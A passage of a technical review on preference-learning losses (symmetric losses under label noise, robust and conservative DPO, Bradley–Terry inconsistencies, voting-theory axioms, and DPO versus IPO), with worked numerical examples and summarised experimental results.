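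Manwani and Sastry proved the result for the plain error rate. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) extended it to every symmetric loss with two classes, including absolute loss on probabilities, which the paper calls the sigmoid loss. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extended it to many classes and showed that it applies to absolute loss but not to log loss or squared loss.

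A decomposition explains the difference. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a term that does not depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. If p is the probability given to the recorded winner, the Brier score splits into

(1 − p)² = (1 − p) − p(1 − p)

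The Brier score, or squared loss, is the sum of two parts. The first is absolute loss. The second is the same whichever response won and is lowest when the prediction is ½. Together they make the expected score lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the effect of the first part by 1 − 2ε and leaves the second unchanged, so the best prediction moves towards ½.

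A symmetric loss has no such balance to disturb, and for the same reason it cannot measure the strength of a preference. Its expected value for one pair is

qℓ(Δ) + (1 − q)(K − ℓ(Δ)) = (2q − 1)ℓ(Δ) + (1 − q)K

For every symmetric loss, the best Δ depends only on whether q is above or below ½, so no symmetric loss can recover the exact value of q.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Flipping labels multiplies the difference in expected loss between two reward models by 1 − 2ε but leaves individual labels about as random as before. Telling the models apart therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

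It also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that, in practice, complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If pair i has its own flip rate εᵢ, a symmetric loss weights that pair by 1 − 2εᵢ. If each pair's gap can be fitted separately, it still gets the right sign, but when pairs share parameters, these weights can change which pairs the model gets wrong.

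In 2014, Ghosh and colleagues proved that if flip rates vary between examples, the model that minimises absolute loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones, provided its clean loss is zero. Otherwise, the model learned from noisy labels has a clean loss of at most the best clean loss divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate. This bound is of little use for preferences. If 70% of judges agree on every pair, the best clean absolute loss is 0.3. With flip rates of up to 20%, the bound is 0.5, which a model can get by predicting 50% for every pair.

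Manwani and Sastry suggest getting around this by defining the correct label as the one an ideal classifier would give. For comparisons, that is the majority's choice. Honest disagreement then counts as label noise with a rate of 1 − q, and the clean error can be zero. This definition is sensible if the aim is to classify, but it treats people who disagree with the majority as mistaken.

Biased errors are a worse problem than variable noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that flips labels according to length, so that shorter responses tend to win. If a bias like this pushes the flip rate above ½ on some pairs, the majority label for those pairs is wrong, and this can't be detected from those labels alone. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that errors correlated with features of the responses are much harder to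 identify and filter than uniform ones.

### Symmetric losses for preferences

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward models and to direct training of a policy. Its method, SymPO, replaces the log loss in DPO with a symmetric loss, such as absolute loss on probabilities or the ramp loss, which is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

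They first extend the theorem to labels that are flipped more often in one direction, for example when the second response is the real winner. Swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the label, so doing this to a random half of the pairs makes the average flip rate the same in both directions. They conclude that a symmetric loss keeps its minimiser in this case too.

That works for judges who favour whichever response they see first, provided the order is random, but not for the paper's own example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose 40% of judges really prefer the GPT-4 response, and 45% of the judgements against it are recorded in its favour. Then 67% of the labels favour it, and swapping positions changes nothing because the error depends on which model wrote the response. Both flip rates (0 and 45%) are below ½, as the paper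 requires, yet absolute loss ranks the GPT-4 response higher even though most judges prefer the other.

Nishimori and colleagues' main theorem concerns the policy. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses in the order of their true rewards, though the sizes of the gaps may be wrong. Under the KL penalty, the best policy raises the probability of responses above some score and lowers that of the rest. Because the ranking is right, this moves probability from worse responses to better ones, and the average true reward rises above the reference policy's. They then show that a broad class of losses, including the common symmetric ones, gives the right ranking with unlimited data if the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward.

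Any improvement over the reference policy, however small, satisfies this guarantee. The guarantee also gives little reason to prefer a symmetric loss. If every pair could have its own gap, log loss would rank the responses correctly too, since uniform flips never change the majority. The advantage of a symmetric loss must come from limited models or limited data, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

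In the first experiment, the "responses" were images of handwritten digits, and the true reward was the digit. The researchers drew labels for 10,000 pairs from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped some of them, trained a small network for 100 epochs and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher. In the second, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives accuracy for the digits and win rates for the language model, in per cent.

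| Flip rate | Digits: log loss | Digits: absolute loss | HH: DPO | HH: absolute loss | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 0.2 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.3 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.4 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

The difference on the digits is large, but memorisation probably explains much of it. A network trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 labels can fit many of the wrong ones, and early stopping might have improved the log-loss results considerably.

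The language-model runs lasted only one epoch, and the differences are smaller. Absolute loss beat DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points at a flip rate of 0.4, but it was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips. That initial lead may be because the original labels contain errors or because absolute loss suited the shared learning rate better. The standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 1.5 points, come from ten rounds of generating responses, so they do not measure how much the results would change with a second training run.

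An older experiment by Ghosh and colleagues compared absolute loss, squared loss on probabilities and log loss. On film reviews with two classes, all three scored about 88% with clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped, absolute loss scored 73.5%, squared loss 65.1% and log loss 64.7%. On ten-class digit images with 60% of labels wrong, squared loss was almost as robust as absolute loss (97.7% against 98.0%, with log loss at 58.9%). Squared loss's robustness apparently doesn't carry over to two classes, the case that matters for preference comparisons.

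A model trained with absolute loss can also learn too little, because the gradient saturates. In the same experiments, absolute loss scored 87.3% on a large set of news articles with clean labels, against 91.3% for log loss. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) found that absolute loss can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets, and proposed (1 − pᵏ)/k as a compromise. This formula equals absolute loss at k = 1 and approaches log loss as k approaches 0.

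### Keeping log loss and modelling the errors

A developer who knows roughly how often judges slip can put the slips into the likelihood instead. The predicted probability that the label favours A becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

Minimizing log loss sets this prediction equal to the recorded share q̃, so σ(Δ) equals q. In the earlier example, the recorded share of 0.74 recovers the original gap of 2.20.

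Christiano and colleagues used this correction in 2017. They assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, and since half of random responses are right by luck, ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better, whereas under the logistic curve the error rate falls towards zero. The correction also limits the effect of a wrong label. If a label contradicts a score gap of 5, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.993 under ordinary log loss, 0.107 under the corrected version and 0.007 under absolute loss.

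Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect on the gap. Its DPO version, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), which treats each label as wrong with probability ε. Flips change the expected loss in the same way, so smoothing labels that already contain flips shrinks the gap a second time, from 1.05 to 0.59 in the example. Smoothing is still useful when each pair has only one label, because it stops the gap from growing without limit.

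Robust DPO subtracts where label smoothing adds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the loss is averaged over label flips, the terms in ℓ(−z) cancel and leave the clean loss ℓ(z), so robust DPO also recovers 2.20. But if a network can memorise its labels, the subtracted term grows with z and the loss falls without limit. For a pair with one label and ε = 0.2, a training run that reaches a gap of 4.6 under log loss would reach about 35 under robust DPO.

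In the SymPO tests, robust DPO did no better than plain DPO, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.4, robust DPO scored 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback. But the paper's appendix gives the robust DPO formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. If the code also used a plus sign, the tests compared SymPO with a rescaled form of label smoothing rather than robust DPO.

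Later methods drop the assumption of a single known ε. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows the flip rate to vary by pair and direction, and learns how to weight the labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates each pair's flip probability from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is and the model's own reward margin. Using the margin is risky because a label that contradicts the model may be a slip, an honest minority judgement or a sign that the model is wrong.

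In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) start from an estimated preference probability for each pair, such as the share of several votes that favored one response, and train against the worst probability within a set distance of it. This avoids estimating errors. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, the method reduces to plain DPO unless the developer smooths the labels first. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the best version scored 35.2% at a flip rate of 0.3, against 36.2% for plain DPO. It scored higher than plain DPO only at a flip rate of 0.6 (29.0% against 27.0%), where the flips reverse every majority.

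### What robustness costs

Modelling the errors preserves the strength of preferences, but the estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed error rate, ε. If the recorded share is 0.74, assuming ε = 0.1 gives a gap of 1.39, ε = 0.2 gives 2.20 and ε = 0.25 gives 3.89. At ε = 0.26, the gap is infinite. Developers can estimate ε by including pairs with an obvious answer and counting the wrong labels, though judges may make more mistakes on difficult pairs. Underestimating ε leaves the gaps too small, which is safer than overestimating it, since that can make them far too large or infinite.

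If only the ranking matters, moderate random errors may not require a special loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels arbitrary reduced a reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Absolute loss is attractive when errors are more common and their rate is unknown. It also partly accounts for preference strength when pairs pull the same parameters in different directions, because it weights each pair by |2q − 1|, which is 0.98 for a 99 to 1 split and 0.02 for a 51 to 49 split.

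With absolute loss, the size of the reward gap between two responses does not reflect how many judges agreed, and this affects a policy trained on those rewards. Suppose 60% of judges consistently prefer A, 40% consistently prefer B, and the reference policy writes both equally often. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, the new policy writes B 40% of the time when it writes either A or B. With absolute loss, the gap keeps growing during training, and the policy eventually almost never writes B, even though no label was wrong.

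## What happens when preferences do not fit a single score per response?

Any split of opinion on one pair of responses corresponds to some reward gap, so one pair can never contradict the Bradley–Terry model. Three responses can. If each of them has a single score, then

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore sum to zero, however large the network that computes the scores.

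### Consistent judges, inconsistent totals

Suppose judges read three explanations of why the sky is blue, and all of them understand the explanations and rank them carefully. If 60% rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A, then 60% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A are 0.41, 2.20 and −0.41. The Bradley–Terry model requires these to sum to zero, but they sum to 2.20. To match the first two preferences, the model would need 93% of judges to prefer A to C.

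The majorities in this example agree on the order A, then B, then C, but majorities can also form a cycle. If three equal groups of judges rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no such cycle. But preferences can be far from Bradley–Terry even without a cycle. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 2.08, slightly less than in the first example, which has no cycle.

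Mixing people is enough to cause the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if every type of user follows a Bradley–Terry model, a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent the whole population. (Uniform label flips break the condition too, since they shrink large log-odds more than small ones.)

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score, holds whenever the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently, given the prompt. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser. A developer who takes all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers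 from a weak one therefore gets data that fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. The scores would measure how likely it is that the strong model, rather than the weak one, wrote a response, so a good fit is not evidence that people share a scale of value.

### How each loss settles the conflict

No three scores can reproduce 60%, 90% and 60%, so the fit under each loss is a compromise. The table shows the best fits to unlimited data when all three pairs are equally common. For squared loss on gaps, the probabilities come from that loss's own linear relation between score gap and probability.

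| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 60% | 90% | 60% | |
| Log loss | 46% | 76% | 74% | B, by 0.15 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 49% | 75% | 74% | B, by 0.04 |
| Squared loss on gaps | 47% | 77% | 73% | B, by 0.07 |
| Absolute loss on probabilities | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% | A, by a growing gap |

Log loss puts B first, even though A is the favourite of 60% of judges, because B beats C by so much. The derivative of the log loss with respect to a response's score is the sum of p − q over the pairs that contain that response. This sum is zero at the minimum, so each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. If judges compare each pair once, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons on average, B wins 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and C wins 0.5. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against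 every opponent, so the scores must be in the same order as these totals.

The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks candidates by their total wins over all rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that ordinary reward learning ranks responses by this rule when judgements depend on something the model can't see, such as who the judge is. The result requires that scores can take any value.

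Squared loss on gaps also ranks responses by Borda count, because its scores are twice the win rates described earlier. In this example the win rates are 56.7% for A and 60% for B, so B's score is 0.07 higher.

Squared loss on probabilities gives less weight to lopsided pairs, where B has its advantage, so B's lead shrinks to 0.04. If preferences were slightly different, with 87% of judges preferring B to C and 63% preferring A to C, B would still have more total wins and log loss would still rank it first, but squared loss on probabilities would rank A first.

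Absolute loss on probabilities still depends only on the majorities, as long as they are compatible. Here A beats B and C, and B beats C, so all three predictions can move towards 1 together. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) proves more generally, for a loss of this form, that raising the score of a response that beats every other always lowers the loss, so there is no finite minimum.

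When the majorities form a cycle, the size of each majority matters again. Minimising absolute loss then leads to the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements, which voting theorists call the Kemeny ranking. Finite scores can't achieve a lower loss, because any set of scores amounts to a lottery over rankings. If one adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and then sorts, the logistic function gives the chance that A finishes ahead of B. The average number of contradictions in a lottery is never below that of its best ranking. In the example there is no cycle, and the ranking A, B, C contradicts 90 of every 300 judgements, against 110 for B, A, C.

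Training may stop before it reaches that point. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so absolute loss at first rewards total wins, like the Borda count. If all scores start at zero and the steps are small, B leads at first, by up to about 0.1. A overtakes it only when the step sizes add up to roughly 25, after the comparison between B and C has saturated. Early stopping can therefore change which response wins as well as the size of the gap. Absolute loss on gaps, with targets of ±1, instead scores A and B equally, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C can't both be 1 if the gap from A to C is also 1.

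*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) tested this way of reading losses as voting rules on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. Its "Soft Kemeny" loss is absolute loss on probabilities with the gap divided by a temperature. It came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than log loss did, and always chose the alternative that beat all others when there was one. But log loss also did badly on the preferences simulated from a single set of utilities. It should have done well there, because total wins and majorities give the same order if the chance of winning rises with the difference in utility. Some of the reported difference may therefore come from how the losses were optimised.

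### The result depends on which pairs people see

When no single score per response explains the preferences, the scores learned with log loss depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that this is because minimising log loss minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency. If such scores did explain the preferences, minimising log loss would recover them from any connected set of pairs, given enough judgements.

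In the A, B, C example, log loss gives A and B the same score if the pair A–B is 1.5 times as common as each of the other pairs. If it is three times as common, A leads by 0.18. The order of A and B also switches at 1.5 under squared loss on gaps, but at 1.125 under squared loss on probabilities. Absolute loss on probabilities puts A first for any mix that includes all three pairs, though this would not hold if the preferences formed a cycle.

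The same thing happens if the developer draws both responses at random and A and B are equally common. Under log loss, B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the responses, and A comes first if C makes up less. So the share of bad explanations in the dataset determines which of the two good ones the model ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could change the ranking without noticing, for example by raising the sampling temperature of the model that writes the responses.

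Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer in each political group and calculated the Borda ranking under different mixes of alternatives. Some change in the mix altered the ranking in 306 questions, about 20%, and altered the top answer in 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough. These figures depend on the model used to turn survey answers into rewards, and survey options are not chatbot responses, but the results suggest that the effect can occur without contrived preferences.

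### Measuring what a score leaves out

Least squares separates the part of the preferences that scores can express from the part they can't. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011) treat the pairwise results as flows along the edges of a network and split them into three orthogonal components. The first comes from scores, the second circulates around triangles of responses, and the third, called the harmonic component, circulates around longer loops, which can happen when some pairs are never compared.

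On the linear scale, the example has flows of 0.2 from A to B, 0.8 from B to C and 0.2 from A to C. The best scores account for −0.07, 0.53 and 0.47 of these, respectively. The remainder is a flow of 0.27 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Because the components are at right angles, their squares add up, and the circulating part makes up 30% of the total squared flow. Xu and colleagues point out that a large harmonic component may reflect incomplete data as well as serious conflict, so a developer who finds one should collect the missing comparisons before concluding that people disagree.

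For log loss, the relevant flows are log-odds. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define the triangle-curl as the average squared sum of the log-odds around three randomly drawn responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They then bound the excess log loss of the best possible scores:

(δ²/6) × triangle-curl ≤ excess log loss ≤ (1/24) × triangle-curl

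The upper bound follows from two facts. First, the curvature of log loss is at most ¼, so the excess is at most an eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. Second, the part of the log-odds that scores can't express has a mean square of one third of the triangle-curl. The lower bound requires all true and predicted probabilities to lie between δ and 1 − δ. A larger network can reduce the loss towards this floor but not below it.

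If the three responses in the example are drawn at random with repeats allowed, the triangle-curl is 1.07. The upper bound is then 0.045 and the lower bound about 0.002, while the actual excess is 0.032. The lower bound proves that some excess is unavoidable, but it is a poor guide to how much, because δ can't exceed the smallest preference probability, which is 0.1 here. The triangle-curl is also currently hard to estimate from data, since many datasets have only one judgement per pair, and Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work.

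*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also considers the features that the reward model uses. If the features can't distinguish two responses, the model must give them the same score, and information about their differences is lost. Finer features recover that information but can reveal preference cycles that no score can express. The paper splits the excess log loss exactly into a part due to lost information and a part due to cycles. On simulated preferences and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as the features became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

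With unlimited data and a perfect fit, extra features can't raise the total loss, because the model could ignore them, so this last result is not a reason to use cruder features. In the two-thirds cycle, a model that can't tell the responses apart and one that can both predict 50% for every pair, so their total loss is the same and only its classification differs. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or features that are not simply added to the earlier ones.

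### Requirements from voting theory

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by the requirements, or axioms, that they satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a consistent ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores follow it.

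When each response can take any score, log loss satisfies Pareto optimality, but the A, B, C example shows that it violates majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that log loss violates both properties if the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Their theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including squared loss on gaps.

A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, and a small example shows how. Suppose responses have two features, x and y, and 60% of judges value x + y while the other 40% value −x. The dataset has responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the two groups rank in opposite orders. Every pair therefore splits 60–40, so the best fit scores the middle response exactly halfway between the other two. The only linear reward that does this puts all its weight on x.

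Adding a near copy of each response hardly changes the fit. If the copy of the last response is at (−0.01, 0.02), all the judges prefer it to the original, because x + y is higher and x is lower. But its fitted reward is lower, because that reward depends only on x. The mistake is only about 0.003 here. Because the reward is linear, the same mistake is a thousand times larger for a response at (−10, 20), which may not be in the dataset.

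Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When judges disagree, the loss penalises large reward gaps in either direction, which limits how large the weights can grow. Comparisons that are common or between widely separated responses then have the most influence over how the weights are set. They prove that the failure can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions in an idealised dataset whose comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal length, though majority consistency can still fail.

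Large groups of human judges are rarely unanimous, as the paper acknowledges. The axiom matters more if the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the comparisons record which response better follows each one. Violating the axiom then means giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

Absolute loss on probabilities satisfies Pareto optimality in this example, since the weights of the 60% group agree with every majority and with the unanimous preference. But Ge and colleagues show that choosing the linear reward with the fewest contradictions can violate Pareto optimality in other cases. Every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can also violate it.

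They also offer a simple way to achieve majority consistency, which is to replace all the labels on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Log loss then puts A first in the main example. This relabelling requires several judgements per pair, and it makes a 51–49 split count as much as a unanimous one. To satisfy both axioms, they propose a rule that ranks responses by how many majority contests each one wins, while respecting unanimous preferences. Computing the ranking means solving a series of linear programs, so the rule isn't a loss that gradient descent could minimise.

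Dong and colleagues cite a partial defence of RLHF by Xiao and colleagues, who prove that it satisfies majority consistency when a single person labels each pair. That is the usual situation, but the majority is then in a sense trivial, because it consists of one person. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a single label has a 40% chance of favouring B.

Scoring B above A, as log loss does, is also not obviously wrong, because 40% of the judges rank A last and none rank B last. A developer who wants an answer that few people will dislike might well choose B, but majority consistency would rule that out.

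### Does averaging over people serve them badly?

One can also judge a method by how satisfied people are with the result, rather than by axioms. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a utility for every response and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies utility gaps by a number k before applying the logistic curve, so users with a larger k choose more predictably.

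They prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be at least about k with no KL penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in k or even without limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback guarantees a distortion of at most about k/2, which is the best guarantee any method can give. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and does so without fitting scores. That policy would always write A in the main example and would write each response a third of the time in the two-thirds cycle.

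Even the best method has a distortion that grows with k because the labels don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. If a pair splits 60–40, every judge may be nearly indifferent, or 60% may be certain of one answer and 40% certain of the other. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require repeated judgements by the same person, which would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who labelled what, no method can learn which responses have the highest average utility.

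In the main reply to Gölz and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those that the reference policy writes. The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab. When the two distributions match and the developer clips the rewards, the distortion of RLHF is at most proportional to k, which is optimal up to a constant. This is reassuring for the standard pipeline, in which people compare responses generated by the reference policy, but less so for a developer who downloads comparisons of other models' outputs.

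There is also a principled argument for averaging. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the limits of comparison data. Comparisons determine each user's rewards only up to an additive constant, and a weighted sum is essentially the only way to combine the rewards that gives the same ranking whatever the constants are.

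But these arguments support averaging users' utilities, whereas log loss averages how often each response wins. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries. One third of users give long, medium and short summaries utilities of 4, 1 and 0, another third give them 0, 1 and 4, and the rest give them 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, so log loss ranks them first. Their fitted score is only about 0.01 higher, so a policy trained with a normal KL penalty would hardly favour them, but it would also fail to favour the long and short summaries, which have higher average utility.

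If people's ratings equalled their utilities, a model trained with squared loss on the ratings would learn each response's average utility, and ranking responses by these averages could never produce a cycle. But one person may give a 4 to a response that another person values equally but rates a 2.

Knowing who made each judgement helps. Suppose someone from every user type labels every pair, and each type follows a Bradley–Terry model. The odds of all choosing A rather than all choosing B are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the types' reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues therefore fit log loss only to the pairs on which all types agree, which recovers the average reward exactly with unlimited data. But this discards many labels. If each type is equally likely to choose either response, three types agree on about a quarter of pairs, and ten types on about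 one in 500. With more than three types, any loss that fits a policy directly and finds the right one must discard every pair with a disagreement.

They tested the idea with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. They resampled the judgements on each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels discarded along the way. When those are taken into account, the ordinary fit to anonymous labels looks fairly good.

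Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids the waste, but the developer has to know the types and train several models. A less demanding method, from Xu and colleagues, fits one common score for everyone, plus personal deviations that stay at zero unless the data strongly support them. They applied it to film ratings from 21 occupational groups and found that farmers, tradesmen and artists differed most from the common ranking, while homemakers and writers were close to it.

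## Does the choice matter more when a policy is fitted directly to comparisons?

A developer who uses a separate reward model can restrain extreme scores twice, when fitting the model and when setting the penalty β for the policy. Direct fitting has only one stage, so the loss that fits the judgements also determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If the reward gap between two responses grows without limit, the policy's probability of giving the less preferred response falls to zero.

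### One recipe, several losses

For two responses A and B, define the log-ratio gap as

h = log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) )

Training has multiplied the odds of writing A rather than B by e^h. At h = 0 the odds are the reference policy's, and at h = 2.3 they are ten times higher. The first section showed that Δ = βh for the best policy. If A won, log loss therefore becomes the DPO loss:

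log(1 + e^(−βh))

Generalised preference optimisation is Tang and colleagues' name for minimising f(βh) for some function f. The losses differ most once the winner is well ahead.

| Loss | f(u), where u = βh | Effect on a gap that is already large |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | widens it, ever more slowly |
| Exponential loss | e^(−u) | widens it, ever more slowly |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 1 / (1 + e^u)² | widens it, ever more slowly |
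| Hinge loss (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | none once u reaches 1 |
| Truncated squared loss | max(0, 1 − u)² | none once u reaches 1 |
| Squared loss on gaps (IPO) | (u − 1)² | pulls it back to 1 |

The full version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also trains the policy to imitate good responses. Hinge loss keeps the gap finite, but the gap is the same whatever the size of the majority. If a share q of judges prefers A, the expected loss for u between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2q − 1)u, which is lowest at u = 1 for every q above ½.

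Near the reference policy, the smooth losses are almost interchangeable. Tang and colleagues expand f around u = 0 and find that each one resembles IPO's squared loss. For log loss, the slope is −½ and the curvature is ¼, so the approximating parabola has its minimum at u = 2, compared with u = 1 for IPO. DPO therefore starts out like IPO with half the penalty, and the two diverge only as the gap grows.

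### IPO maximises a win rate

IPO starts from a different goal. Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and let v(A) be the chance that A beats a random response from μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

average v − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

The penalty strength has its own letter, τ, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while log-odds can be any size. The same number therefore restrains IPO more than DPO. Putting v and τ in place of r and β in the exact solution gives

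h = ( v(A) − v(B) ) / τ

A developer could fit h to this target by squared error, but the data contain only a label y for each pair, not v. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that y/τ can serve as the target instead.

To see why, write h = g(A) − g(B), where g is the log-probability ratio of a single response. When expanded, the two squared errors differ, apart from constants, only in the average of h times the target. Averaged over opponents, y is v(A) when A is held fixed and 1 − v(B) when B is held fixed. Since A and B come from the same distribution, the average of hy is the average of g(A)(2v(A) − 1). Multiplying h by the original target, v(A) − v(B), gives g(A)v(A) + g(B)v(B) − g(A)v(B) − g(B)v(A). If A and B are independent, the products g(A)v(B) and g(B)v(A) each average to half the average of g, because the average win rate is ½. The total is again the average of g(A)(2v(A) − 1).

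Each judgement can enter the loss twice, once in each order. The winner's order has target 1/τ and the loser's has target 0, and adding the two squares gives, up to constants,

( h − 1/(2τ) )²

This is squared loss on gaps, with Δ = 2τh and a target of 1, so the β that Tang and colleagues use for IPO equals 2τ.

The derivation fails if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws from one distribution, for example if a strong model writes one and a weak model the other. Suppose again that 90% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 98.8% prefer A to C, but the dataset never pairs A with C. IPO can then fit both pairs exactly, which implies that A's win rate is 80 percentage points above C's. Half the responses in this dataset are B, and against a response drawn at random from it, A would win 82% of the time and C 18%, a difference of 64 points. IPO still ranks the responses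 sensibly here, but it no longer maximises the win rate it was designed to maximise.

### When one response always wins

Suppose every judge prefers A to B, and the reference policy produces both equally often. The DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap h grows, whatever β is, so the best policy never produces B. Under IPO, A always beats B and ties with itself, so its average win rate against the reference policy is v(A) = ¾, and v(B) = ¼. This makes h = 0.5/τ, so the policy produces A with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and approaches ½ as the penalty τ grows.

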